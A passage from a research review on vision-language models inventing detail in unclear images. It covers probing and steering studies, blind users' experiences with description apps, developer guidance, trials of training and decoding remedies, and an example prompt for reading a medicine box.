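| Impossible questions about dice, seesaws and similar scenes | Impossible questions about the scenes in the wall videos | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The most striking result is the 0.91 on the impossible questions. Those questions use unedited videos, so the probe couldn't have relied on detecting a wall. The signal was still there in most cases where the model had made something up (last column). Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video gave broadly similar results.

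These figures are somewhat optimistic, since each comes from the best of 37 layers, chosen using the test results. The last row of the table also shows that the signal doesn't always transfer, even from one set of impossible questions to another.

### Turning the signal up and down

Steering can test whether a signal like this affects what the model writes. Pramono and colleagues subtracted the average vector for answerable cases from the average vector for unanswerable ones at one layer. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's vectors while it replied to an answerable question, or subtracted it for an unanswerable one. If this direction affects whether the model answers, adding it should make the model abstain on questions it could have answered, and subtracting it should make the model answer questions on which it should abstain.

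The models were tested with the ordinary prompt and again with the one that tells them to say "I don't know" rather than guess. The table shows how often the models abstained before and after the strongest steering, averaged over eight combinations of direction and test questions.

| Model | Answerable, ordinary prompt | Answerable, "I don't know" prompt | Unanswerable, ordinary prompt | Unanswerable, "I don't know" prompt |
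|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0% → 1% | 11% → 54% | 10% → 4% | 67% → 32% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3% → 17% | 25% → 39% | 47% → 40% | 78% → 70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | 13% → 50% | 16% → 50% | 41% → 35% | 52% → 34% |

Subtracting the direction also made the model abstain less often than it does without steering. This suggests that the direction has some part in the model's normal behaviour, and that adding it doesn't merely produce an artificial refusal.

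In Qwen3-VL, adding the direction had almost no effect under the ordinary prompt but worked well once the prompt mentioned "I don't know". Pramono and colleagues describe this as a gate between the internal signal and the output. The gate was only partial in Gemma and absent in LLaVA, so it isn't a general property of vision-language models. It may simply reflect instruction following, since the ordinary prompt asks for a final answer and a model trained to comply may keep giving one even when the internal signal against answering is strong.

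The researchers acknowledge that the direction might represent a general tendency to hedge rather than missing evidence. But the size of the push does not by itself explain why the model abstains. In Qwen3-VL, a push along the direction from the wall videos raised abstention on answerable questions about dice, seesaws and similar scenes from 18% to 90%. In the opposite experiment, an equal push along the direction from the videos that stop too early raised abstention on answerable questions from the wall set only from 0% to 2%.

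The directions for a hidden outcome and an unfinished event were almost at right angles, so Qwen3-VL seems to represent the two differently. It might represent a blurred label in yet another way, but TRAPSBench doesn't include blurred labels.

### Weaker and missing signals

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, found a similar dependence on why a question can't be answered. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's vector down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then strengthened the features associated with abstaining and weakened those associated with answering in LLaVA-1.6.

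Steering with sparse features raised correct abstentions on UNK-VQA's multiple-choice questions from 33% to 50%, but lowered accuracy on the answerable questions from 38% to 32%. Steering with the model's ordinary vectors did nearly as well. Sparse-feature steering worked best when the question didn't fit the image or the answer options didn't fit the question. When the only problem was that the correct option was missing, it did worse than rejecting answers that the model gave a low probability.

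Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, found almost no signal of whether a question could be answered from the image. They tested InstructBLIP on 10,000 examples from UNK-VQA, using the model's confidence, a CLIP comparison of image and question, and several probes. None of these had an AUROC above 0.55. A more flexible probe reached 0.77 on its training data but only 0.51 on new questions, which suggests it had memorised the examples.

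This seems to contradict the results from VAD-R and TRAPSBench, but Kim and colleagues tested an older model, InstructBLIP. They also probed its connector and its representation of the question, not the later layers of the language model, where He and Chen found the clearest separation. Whether an image answers a question depends on both, so the signal may not exist until the language model has combined them. UNK-VQA's "unanswerable" label is also broad. Fewer than a quarter of the examples with that label lacked information in the image, and the rest were ambiguous, hard to understand or dependent on outside knowledge. However, the signals were also weak for the examples with missing information.

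Kim and colleagues also removed the part of the image most relevant to each question. This lowered InstructBLIP's confidence in its original answer by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.03 when they removed a random area of the same size. But the size of the drop was no better than chance at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones (AUROC 0.50). A model can rely heavily on a blurred label when it makes up a name, so its use of the image doesn't show that the image contained enough information to answer the question.

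### What survives the image encoder

Suppose two photos differ only in one digit of a phone number, and shrinking makes them identical. Every later step in the model will then be identical too, so neither probes nor steering could recover the digit. The model could still register that something is illegible, because a smudge where a number should be looks different from a sharp number. But if shrinking turns a distant bird into the same grey as the sky, nothing in the image shows that a detail has been lost.

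TRAPSBench gives some evidence that obvious gaps produce a stronger signal. A simple classifier that compared Qwen3-VL's vectors with the averages for each group caught 89% of the videos in which a wall hid the outcome, 47% of those with a bridge and 34% of those with a tunnel. It caught at most 18% of any type of video that stopped too early. A label slightly too small to read may produce a weak signal, closer to the tunnel's than the wall's.

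VAD-R is closer to this situation, since about half of its unanswerable questions concern details that are too small or low in resolution. But its labels describe what a viewer could determine from the photo, so they don't identify details that a person can make out but that are lost when the model's software shrinks the image. Neither benchmark probed those details separately.

For that case, the only evidence comes from models' replies. In Vohra and Xu's test with random codes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave high confidence scores for 98% of the codes that were far too small to read. In every one of those replies, the model had reported that the code was unreadable, and the high score referred to that judgement, so the scores don't show overconfidence. The ring around each code made it obvious that there was something to read. Gemini's confident wrong answers about real photos are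 harder to interpret, because outside researchers can't examine its internal activations to tell whether it registered the lost detail.

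## Reports from people and companies using these systems

Blind and low-vision people often ask vision-language models for details that a photo may not show clearly, such as the dosage on a medicine label. Many of their photos are blurred or badly framed, and they can't check the answer by looking. Studies of these users show that models invent detail in everyday use as well as in benchmarks. The studies provide less evidence about how often this happens, and little about whether the wording of the request caused it.

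### Two weeks with a description app

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 blind and low-vision people each used an app called VisionPal for two weeks in late 2024. They photographed whatever they liked, GPT-4o described each photo in one sentence, and they could then ask follow-up questions. The app saved the photos and conversations, so the researchers could check the answers against the images instead of relying on participants' memories.

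Participants made 551 diary entries, and 92% of the first descriptions contained no errors. They also asked 626 follow-up questions, 549 of which the researchers judged answerable from the photo. GPT-4o gave partly or wholly false answers to 22% of those, and did worst when asked to read text:

| | Reading text (156 questions) | Everything else (393 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, though sometimes incomplete | 41% | 72% |
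| Partly or wholly false | 35% | 17% |
| Declined | 18% | 8% |
| Ignored the question or failed to reply | 6% | 3% |

Of the text questions that GPT-4o answered, 46% received an answer containing something false. Many of these errors were easy to miss, such as a wrong cooking time or a dosage of 100 mg confused with 200 mg. Participants tended to discover the errors when they acted on an answer or asked someone. One had trouble boarding a plane because the app had misread the seat number. Another asked whether a cheese had blue mould, and the app answered no, but a friend could see the mould.

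We would expect this gap between first descriptions and follow-up answers if demands for detail cause errors. A one-sentence description can mention any detail, whereas a follow-up answer has to address the one the participant asked about. But participants usually asked about things the description had left out, which were probably harder to see. The study did not compare these questions with less demanding requests for the same details.

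A person could answer each of the 549 questions from the photo, but GPT-4o may have received a much less detailed version. Under the resizing rules in OpenAI's developer guide, the model's default setting shrinks a photo of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels to 1,024 × 768, so a letter 60 pixels tall ends up about 15 pixels tall. Current models can receive more detailed images, so they might get some of these questions right.

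The published error rates leave out the other 77 questions, the clearest cases of asking for too much, which the researchers judged unanswerable because the photo was too blurred, too close or missing something. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues report that GPT-4o still attempted a confident-sounding answer when text was unreadable, but they don't say how many times. When it declined to read something, it was mostly because it had classed the content as sensitive. It read one participant's letter about salary payments in full but refused to read similar details on another's mail. Users could therefore learn little from a refusal about whether the text was legible.

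Participants rated the app's trustworthiness 3.8 out of 5 on average, and only 26 of the 446 entries with ratings got one of the two lowest scores. All the participants were experienced users of such apps, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the answers alone. People without that experience or warning might be more trusting.

### Products that people can recognise and models can't

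In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people about using AI to identify products, then tested four models on 1,859 photos blind people had taken of products. Sighted researchers identified what each photo showed, sometimes by searching online, and discarded any photo they couldn't identify with confidence. The team prompted the models for details such as the brand and variety, and discouraged vague language.

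| Model | No flaws (729 photos) | One flaw (460 photos) | Several flaws (670 photos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 82.8% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 78.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 55.7% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 48.3% | 27.8% |

The figures are the share of captions that got the product, brand and variety right. The flaws were mostly blur, bad framing and rotation.

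The researchers also marked a caption wrong if it left out the brand, so not all of the remaining captions were inventions. For a can of Manwich sauce with most of the logo out of view, GPT-4.1 was marked wrong for writing that the brand was not fully visible. Other captions were plainly made up. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as Dole sliced strawberries in syrup, with a blue Dole logo and a picture of strawberries. For a badly framed 12-pack of Sprite Zero, three models named Pepsi and GPT-4.1 named Dr Pepper. The models probably read the word "Zero" and filled in a brand that often appears with it.

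The prompt stayed the same, so it can't explain why the models did so much worse on flawed photos. It may still have led to more errors, because a model told to avoid vague language is probably less likely to write "a can of food". Garg and colleagues didn't test a prompt that allowed such answers.

### Real questions with uncertain labels

The product photos came from VizWiz, which is also the usual source of real questions from blind people. The original VizWiz app sent each photo and question to helpers such as crowd workers, years before vision-language models could answer. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) collected answers from ten crowd workers for each of 31,173 questions from the app. The workers could write "Unsuitable Image" if the photo was too poor, for example all black or too blurred, or "Unanswerable" if the answer wasn't in the photo.

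These requests came from people who wanted the answer, unlike questions that researchers write to trick a model. But these people mostly expected a human helper to reply, and someone asking an AI app may phrase a question differently or ask for more detail.

VizWiz's labels for whether a question can be answered are also uncertain. Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, hired 20 people with experience of describing images for blind users to write longer answers to 600 VizWiz questions. Crowd workers had labelled 230 of the questions unanswerable, but the experts answered 99 of those. They also failed to answer 61 of the 370 questions labelled answerable, in some cases because they didn't recognise the object. A model that answers a question labelled unanswerable may therefore have invented something, or it may have made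 out what most of the crowd workers couldn't.

### Judging an answer without seeing the photo

Huh and colleagues had 20 blind and low-vision people and 20 sighted people rate long answers from experts, GPT-4V and an early version of Gemini. Sighted raters who could see the photos scored Gemini's answers as significantly less correct than the others. Blind raters found the answers from all three sources about equally plausible, with an average score of 0.84 out of 1.

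In interviews, the blind raters said that very detailed answers seemed more likely to be correct, and answers that expressed uncertainty seemed less likely. GPT-4V often mentioned that a photo was blurred, and it flagged 82% of the unanswerable questions as ones it couldn't answer. Gemini flagged only 14%, yet the raters trusted its short, confident answers.

Raters can reasonably score a hedged answer lower for plausibility, because it is probably less likely to be right. The problem is that Gemini lost nothing by leaving the hedges out. This doesn't mean that users want false confidence. One participant in the VisionPal study asked for answers like "I can't be too sure, but based on what I see, this is probably...".

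More than half of the people whom Garg and colleagues surveyed rarely or never checked a product description with a sighted person. Respondents ranked missing information as the error they encountered most often, well ahead of completely made-up captions. That ranking may partly reflect which errors people notice. Someone who wants to know the type of beans can tell when a caption leaves it out, but may have no reason to doubt a caption that gives the wrong type.

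According to *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), people who check descriptions use their other senses, retake the photo from another angle or run it through several apps. Comparing apps works only if the apps make different mistakes. Three of the four models misidentified the Sprite as Pepsi, and the three tools survey respondents used most (Be My AI, Seeing AI and ChatGPT) all relied on GPT-4-class models from OpenAI. In an earlier experiment that Garg and colleagues cite, blind participants caught only about half of an object recogniser's mistakes, even with repeated attempts.

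Users may also blame themselves. Participants interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) tended to blame failures on bad photos, and one used the phrase "garbage in, garbage out". They often had no way to tell whether the photo or the system was at fault. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites research in which some blind users thought AI systems were more authoritative than they are, which makes errors even harder to catch.

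### Medicine packages and medical scans

Medicine labels often have small print, and misreading them can be dangerous. Of the 86 survey respondents, 39 mostly or almost always relied on AI alone to read them, although several of the tools carry warnings against it. Respondents described being given completely wrong medicine names, and one found a mistake by phoning the pharmacy after a prescription seemed to be taking too long to finish. The survey didn't collect the photos, so it is unclear whether the names were legible in them.

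Garg and colleagues also mention an analysis of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packages, only 46% of which were legible. Their own test excluded products the researchers couldn't identify, so it probably understates how often real photos of medicine lack the detail people need.

For one pair of photos, the test results include both the image flaws and the models' answers. Both photos show the same box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, blurred and turned on its side. In the first, half of the "M" is out of frame, and two models called the product "Aucinex". GPT-4.1 and Gemini got the name right but left out "maximum strength". In the second, taken from a slightly different position, the whole "M" is visible, and all the models except Llama identified the product correctly.

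The captions also disagree about the number of tablets. Gemini gave 40 for the first photo and 10 for the second, and GPT-4.1 gave 14 for the second. At most one of these counts can be right, but the researchers marked both captions of the second photo correct because they got the product, brand and variety right. Even careful human scorers can miss an invented number if they aren't checking it.

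OpenAI says its models are unsuitable for specialised images such as CT scans and advises against using them for medical advice. Anthropic says Claude can analyse general medical images but is "not designed to interpret complex diagnostic scans such as CTs or MRIs". Models can still answer despite these warnings. In Vohra's missing-image test, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 both entered diagnoses for images that nobody had attached.

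### What developers warn about

The two guides cover recent flagship models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Both companies list counting, rotated images and small or unclear text as sources of error, but neither guide gives an error rate.

Anthropic comes closer to describing invented detail, using the word "hallucinate" in its warning about poor-quality, rotated or tiny images (under 200 pixels). Its guide also tells developers not to use Claude for tasks that need perfect precision unless a person oversees the results. OpenAI warns more generally that a model "may generate incorrect descriptions or captions in certain scenarios". Neither list of limitations mentions that a model may guess at text it can't read, or that demanding an exact answer could encourage it to guess.

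Most of the practical advice is about the photo. For users of Claude's own app, Anthropic recommends images of at least 1,000 × 1,000 pixels. In its developer guide, the company advises against cropping out important context just to enlarge text. Developers can also have Anthropic's software return an error for an oversized image instead of shrinking it. They could use that error to prompt the user for a closer photo before any detail is lost.

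Cohere, another AI company, says as a rule of thumb that if a person has trouble reading the text in an image, the model will too. But models can also fail on images that people can make out. People had identified every product in Garg and colleagues' photos, yet GPT-4.1 failed on a quarter of the flawed ones. A sighted user who can read a label may wrongly assume that the model can too.

A blind user may not be able to apply the rule. Asked what was hardest about getting a description, two-thirds of the survey respondents who answered chose taking a good photo. Some apps report that a photo is blurred or badly framed, but respondents complained that the apps often didn't explain how to fix it. Only six of the 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they would know why a photo wasn't good enough.

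## Trials of remedies

Testing a remedy can also help show what causes invented detail. If a model invents less after training that doesn't change its image encoder, weak vision can't have been the only cause. But a model can invent less by saying less or refusing more questions, so any loss of correct detail or useful answers matters as much as the improvement.

### Training models to question the request

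Khayatan and colleagues followed HalluScope with HalluVL-DPO, a training method based on direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. For a question about the high heels in a picture that has none, the preferred answer points out that they are missing and the rejected answer describes them. The models wrote most of these answers themselves, with hints that pushed them towards a right or wrong answer.

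For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −w × log σ(β × (p − r))

Here p is the logarithm of how many times more probable the preferred answer has become since training began, and r is the same for the rejected answer. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable. The weight w is 3 when only the preferred answer rejects a false presupposition and 1 when the two answers are nearly the same, so pairs with the clearest contrast count most.

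The training changed only the language part of each model. These are the results before and after:

| Model | Rejects a false presupposition | Denies a plausible absent object when asked directly | Confirms a present object | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 5.9% → 84.7% | 58.5% → 81.3% | 94.9% → 84.3% | 13.9% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 58.0% → 82.8% | 85.3% → 84.8% | 93.3% → 92.0% | 6.6% → 4.9% |
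| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.4% → 75.3% | 80.7% → 82.2% | 94.1% → 93.9% | 7.0% → 6.5% |

(The first three columns of results average HalluScope's two sets of photos.)

The Qwen2-VL results are the clearest evidence about causes. After training, the model was no better at denying absent objects when asked directly, but it rejected false presuppositions 25 points more often. The training evidently changed how it handled the question without changing what it could see.

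After training, the models accepted fewer true presuppositions on another benchmark, CP-Bench, which has 750 questions about absent objects and 750 about present ones. Qwen2-VL's rejection of false presuppositions rose from 19% to 75%, but its acceptance of true ones fell from 88% to 70%. LLaVA-1.5's acceptance of true presuppositions fell from 100% to 72%. Khayatan and colleagues describe a "moderate decrease" in recognising present objects, which fits the results on HalluScope's direct questions but understates the loss on CP-Bench. The models still got better at telling true presuppositions from false ones. For Qwen2-VL, the share of false presuppositions rejected minus the share of true ones not accepted rose from 7 points to 45.

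A competing method, SENTINEL, trains models to avoid inventing objects in descriptions. It cut LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_I further than HalluVL-DPO did, to 2.2%, but the model then rejected only 4.8% of false presuppositions, slightly fewer than before training. So a model can almost stop inventing objects in its captions and still, when asked, describe the logo on a cap that isn't there. The two problems seem to have at least partly separate causes.

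Training can also make a model more likely to reject a type of question without making it any better at checking the image. After training with another method, Antidote, LLaVA-1.5 rejected 82% of false presuppositions but denied the same absent objects only 54% of the time when asked about them directly. For at least 28% of the photos, then, it rejected a question that presupposed an absent object, such as one about the logo on a cap, but answered "yes" when asked whether the object was there.

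### Making the model decide before it answers

He and Chen found that models carry an internal signal of whether a question is answerable but usually answer even when it isn't. Their remedy, Rep2Act, requires the model to write a single letter first, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, and then give its reasoning and reply.

Two estimates determine the letter. One comes from a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations just before the model replies. The other comes from the probabilities the model assigns to A and U as its next token.

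P(answerable) = α × P(classifier) + (1 − α) × P(next token)

If the total is below 0.5, the model writes U. He and Chen set α to 0.5 for Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 0.15 for the 7B version. During training, they penalised both narrow margins between the two letters and explanations that fitted the wrong letter as well as the right one.

The last column below gives what He and Chen call action accuracy, the share of VAD-R's test questions on which the model correctly chose whether to answer.

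| Model and method | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions attempted | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, simply asked | 13.3% | 100% | 56.7% |
| 3B, asked whether the image can answer | 68.0% | 81.3% | 74.7% |
| 3B, Rep2Act | 86.0% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| 7B, simply asked | 18.5% | 100% | 59.3% |
| 7B, asked whether the image can answer | 90.1% | 76.8% | 83.4% |
| 7B, Rep2Act | 89.3% | 88.0% | 88.7% |

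The paper's main result is the 7B model's rise from 59.3% to 88.7%, but asking the model a yes/no question about whether a question is answerable achieves 24 of those 29 points without training. The training's added benefit for the 7B model is fewer needless refusals, which fall from 23% of answerable questions to 12%. Training helps the 3B model more. Rep2Act also produces a full reply rather than only a yes/no judgement.

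Forcing the decision seems to matter in itself. When He and Chen fine-tuned the 3B model on example replies without the letter, the best version reached 77.7% and declined to answer only 63% of the unanswerable questions. This fits their view that much of the problem is a failure to act after recognising that the evidence is missing.

The skill didn't transfer well, though. On two benchmarks that Rep2Act hadn't trained on, the 3B model's action accuracy rose only from 53.3% to 56.8% (TUBench) and from 50.6% to 55.4% (UNK-VQA). He and Chen emphasise that its F1 score on TUBench was higher than GPT-4o's, 53.3% to 52.2%, but GPT-4o was right about answerability slightly more often. Rep2Act may have learned what VAD-R's small and hidden details look like rather than how to tell in general when evidence is missing. But it didn't start declining to read text. On TextVQA, which tests reading text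 in photos, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points for the 3B model and 0.1 for the 7B.

A model can also invent details when it declines a question. One method in the comparison used a classifier to detect unanswerable questions, started the reply with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because" and let the untrained 3B model finish the sentence. The method made the right decision about whether to answer 81% of the time, but only 26% of its replies had correct content, compared with 30% for the model alone. Often the model correctly declined but made up the reason.

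### Steering compared with a cautious prompt

Dr. No, the steering method from Hasanov and colleagues, does not require retraining the model. To limit needless refusals, it uses a gate that strengthens the steering when features linked to abstention are already active.

The obvious alternative is to tell the model to refuse if the evidence is insufficient. With this prompt, LLaVA-1.6 declined 94% of the unanswerable questions in UNK-VQA, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell to 6%, compared with 32% with Dr. No. Hasanov and colleagues' main score, the harmonic mean of the results on the two kinds of question, was 38.7 for Dr. No, 35.2 for the unmodified model and 11.5 for the prompt.

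MM-UPD gives a different result. It pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version, and a model gets credit only if it handles both correctly.

| What makes the question unsolvable | Unmodified | Cautious prompt | Dr. No |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct option is missing | 24.6% | 37.7% | 30.2% |
| The options don't fit the question | 37.2% | 50.5% | 45.5% |
| The question doesn't fit the image | 53.4% | 52.3% | 57.6% |

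Hasanov and colleagues write that Dr. No improved on the prompt in all three sets, but their figures show this only for the last one. Steering was safer on UNK-VQA, but it isn't generally better than prompting.

A cautious prompt also hurts some models' performance more than others'. In TRAPSBench, allowing GPT-5 to say "I don't know" barely affected its accuracy on answerable questions, while a similar instruction made LLaVA-1.6 nearly useless on UNK-VQA. The instruction may mainly make a small model refuse more often.

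### Captions with fewer inventions and the same coverage

In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared cautionary prompts with training. InstructBLIP invented 2% to 5% of the objects it mentioned when asked for a short caption or summary, depending on the wording, and 26% to 27% when asked for a detailed one.

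Researchers first wrote a set of prompts warning against various sources of hallucination and put one, chosen at random, before each request. They then used reinforcement learning, scoring each caption the model wrote and adjusting 20 vectors placed before the request to raise the scores. These vectors act like an instruction that isn't made of words. The training left the model itself unchanged.

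The choice of score made a large difference:

| Version of InstructBLIP | CHAIR_I | CHAIR_S | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 59.1% | 71.3% |
| With cautionary prompts | 20.9% | 45.1% | 63.1% |
| Trained on CHAIR alone | 6.3% | 14.4% | 20.6% |
| Trained on CHAIR and coverage | 6.8% | 17.8% | 70.2% |

When the score depended only on avoiding invented objects, the model learned to mention very little. Nguyen and colleagues fixed this by rewarding the harmonic mean of precision and coverage. They also penalised word choices that strayed too far from the original model's, to keep the captions readable.

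When describing one photo of a skier, the original model invents a snowboarder doing a trick, cheering spectators and a chairlift. The trained version describes the skier's red jacket, black pants and poles, and notes that nobody else is visible.

This is strong evidence that weak vision is not the only cause of invented detail. The image encoder and language model stayed the same, yet CHAIR_I fell by almost three-quarters and coverage hardly changed. InstructBLIP must already have had information that distinguished most of the invented objects from the real ones. Weak vision could still explain why the model was uncertain about part of a scene, but it could have left that part out of the description instead of adding spectators.

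The captions also shrank, from 110 tokens to 81. In Wei and colleagues' tests, InstructBLIP's CHAIR_I rose by about 0.14 points per word, so cutting 29 words would lower it by about 4 points. It actually fell by 19 points, so the shorter captions probably explain only a small part of the drop.

The biggest weakness is that the training score closely resembles the test. Both cover the same 80 types of object, so the model may invent fewer of those but no fewer of anything else. For Visual Genome, which has a wider range of objects, Nguyen and colleagues used CCEval instead of CHAIR. The share of invented objects fell less there, from 22.3% to 15.6%, and they don't report coverage. Neither measure checks colours, materials or text. The researchers also trained each version only once.

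### Keeping earlier sentences from misleading later ones

In 2024, Feng and colleagues tested a different cause, the influence of the model's own earlier text. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 wrote an opening sentence containing the word "several" and then favoured "five" as the number of people in the scene. When the researchers hid that sentence, the model favoured "four".

Their method, Differentiated Beam Decoding, prevents this at first by writing separate statements in parallel:

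1. The model starts five to seven short statements about the image at once, and none of them can influence the wording of another through its context.
2. At each step, the software favours continuations that are probable but differ from the other statements, so that they cover different parts of the picture.
3. It selects up to ten finished statements.
4. The model combines them into one caption while looking at the image again.

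Feng and colleagues measured the results with their CLIP-based versions of recall (how much of the image the caption covers) and precision (how well the caption fits the image). Compared with ordinary decoding, LLaVA-1.5's recall rose from 26.1 to 26.5 and its precision from 28.8 to 28.9. MiniGPT-4's recall rose from 26.2 to 27.1, while its precision fell from 26.3 to 26.1. These changes are consistent with adding a little detail without much loss of precision, but they are too small to answer the paper's question of whether more detail must bring more hallucination.

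The method doesn't isolate the effect of earlier text either, because it also replaces the request for a description with a request for "a random fact of the image", which lets the model choose something it can see clearly. The final step produces an ordinary caption, so errors in earlier sentences can again lead to errors in later ones.

The same paper suggests why removing the earlier text might not help much. Across 500 images, the objects that models mentioned later in their captions were smaller on average, so they would be harder to recognise even without misleading sentences before them.

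### An improvement that mostly disappears at equal length

In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress words that the image doesn't support. Their method, SAFE, runs the model twice for each word, once normally and once with the visual information set to zero.

Δ = log(probability with the image) − log(probability without it)

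If the model gives "chair" a probability of 30% with the image and 28% without it, Δ is only 0.07, because the language prior already makes the word likely. If "zebra" goes from 0.1% without the image to 30% with it, Δ is 5.7. SAFE lowers the scores of words with a low Δ, most strongly near the start of the response.

For detailed captions by LLaVA-1.5, the comparison with ordinary beam search (which keeps several candidate captions and picks the most probable) looks like this:

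| Method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.2% | 16.2% | 76.4% | 102.6 |
| SAFE | 53.0% | 14.8% | 74.6% | 95.3 |

SAFE's captions were about 7% shorter, so Zhao and colleagues divided CHAIR_S by the average length. They report 0.60 for SAFE and 0.62 for beam search, but dividing the figures in the table gives 0.56 for SAFE and 0.55 for beam search, which reverses the order. They don't explain the discrepancy, which may come from counting words differently. Either way, the adjustment leaves little or no improvement. On another model, Shikra, SAFE did worse than two competing methods after the same adjustment.

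SAFE did much better on MMHal-Bench, where the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 76% to 44%. The answers were only about 5% shorter, too little to explain the drop. However, the benchmark has just 96 questions and a single GPT-based grader, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge may favour SAFE's cautious style. SAFE also takes about twice as much computation as comparable methods.

The experiment is some evidence that models rely less on the image as they write. LLaVA-1.5's average Δ fell from 0.39 in the first half of its captions to 0.07 in the second. But the run without the image still had the earlier part of the caption as input. Once a caption mentions a kitchen, "sink" becomes likely with or without the picture, so Δ would fall even if the model kept using the image just as much. Δ was also a poor predictor of which words were invented (AUROC 0.59).

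### Enlarging the detail

Cropping and zooming test the opposite explanation, that the model invents detail because it can't see well enough. Enlarged sections raised accuracy in the experiments on large photos and architectural drawings. The results also bear on invention, because when the models in Vohra and Xu's test were given tiles, they correctly answered some questions they had confidently got wrong, as well as answering some they had declined to answer.

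That result covers only questions that the models got right with the tiles, so it leaves out any that the tiles made worse. Every question also had an answer somewhere in the photo, so the test can't show what a model does when a label is still unreadable after being enlarged, a case in which it might still guess.

A crop can also help a model check whether an object is present. Khayatan and colleagues used this to label photos for HalluScope. A separate detector marked where an object might be, and Qwen2-VL examined that region along with a description of the whole photo. In one case the detector had labeled a shopping bag as a handbag, and Qwen2-VL correctly rejected the label. Khayatan and colleagues cite earlier work in which looking at a region gave more reliable answers about an object's presence than looking at the full image.

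Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Geigle and colleagues, which found that tying a model's words more closely to regions of the image doesn't always reduce hallucination.

### Two prompts for one photo

Imagine a phone photo of a medicine box. The brand name is sharp, a thumb covers part of the strength, and the expiry date is a smear. The batch number, if there is one, is on a side facing away from the camera. A prompt that invites invention would be:

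> Describe this box in full detail. Give the brand, strength, number of tablets, batch number and expiry date. Do not leave anything out.

A better prompt would be:

> Copy only the text you can read clearly on this box. Then list the brand, strength, number of tablets, batch number and expiry date. If the photo does not clearly show one of these, write "cannot tell". If you can read only part of an item, give that part and mark it incomplete.

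The most relevant support for the second prompt comes from VAD-R's questions about text and symbols, although only 21 were unanswerable and 21 answerable. When simply asked the questions, GPT-5.4 mini declined 29% of the unanswerable ones. When He and Chen asked it whether the questions could be answered from the image, it recognised all 21 unanswerable ones and still accepted 18 of the answerable ones. Results from VizWiz and TRAPSBench also support giving explicit permission to abstain.

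The better prompt doesn't assume that the box shows a batch number. HalluScope suggests that such assumptions often mislead models. The prompt also allows "cannot tell" for each item. In the experiments with forms, GPT-5.5 made up an answer every time the form left no way to report missing information. The prompt doesn't ask why an item is unreadable, because the method that began replies with "Sorry" showed that a model can correctly decline to answer and then invent the reason.

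These experiments tested parts of the prompt separately, so they don't predict how often the whole prompt would work. Testing it on sharp photos as well would show whether it makes a model refuse questions it could answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised all 21 unanswerable text questions but accepted only 6 of the 21 answerable ones, and a cautious prompt greatly reduced LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on UNK-VQA. For a medicine box, some extra refusals may be worth accepting, because "cannot tell", unlike a made-up expiry date, gives the user a reason to take a closer photo.
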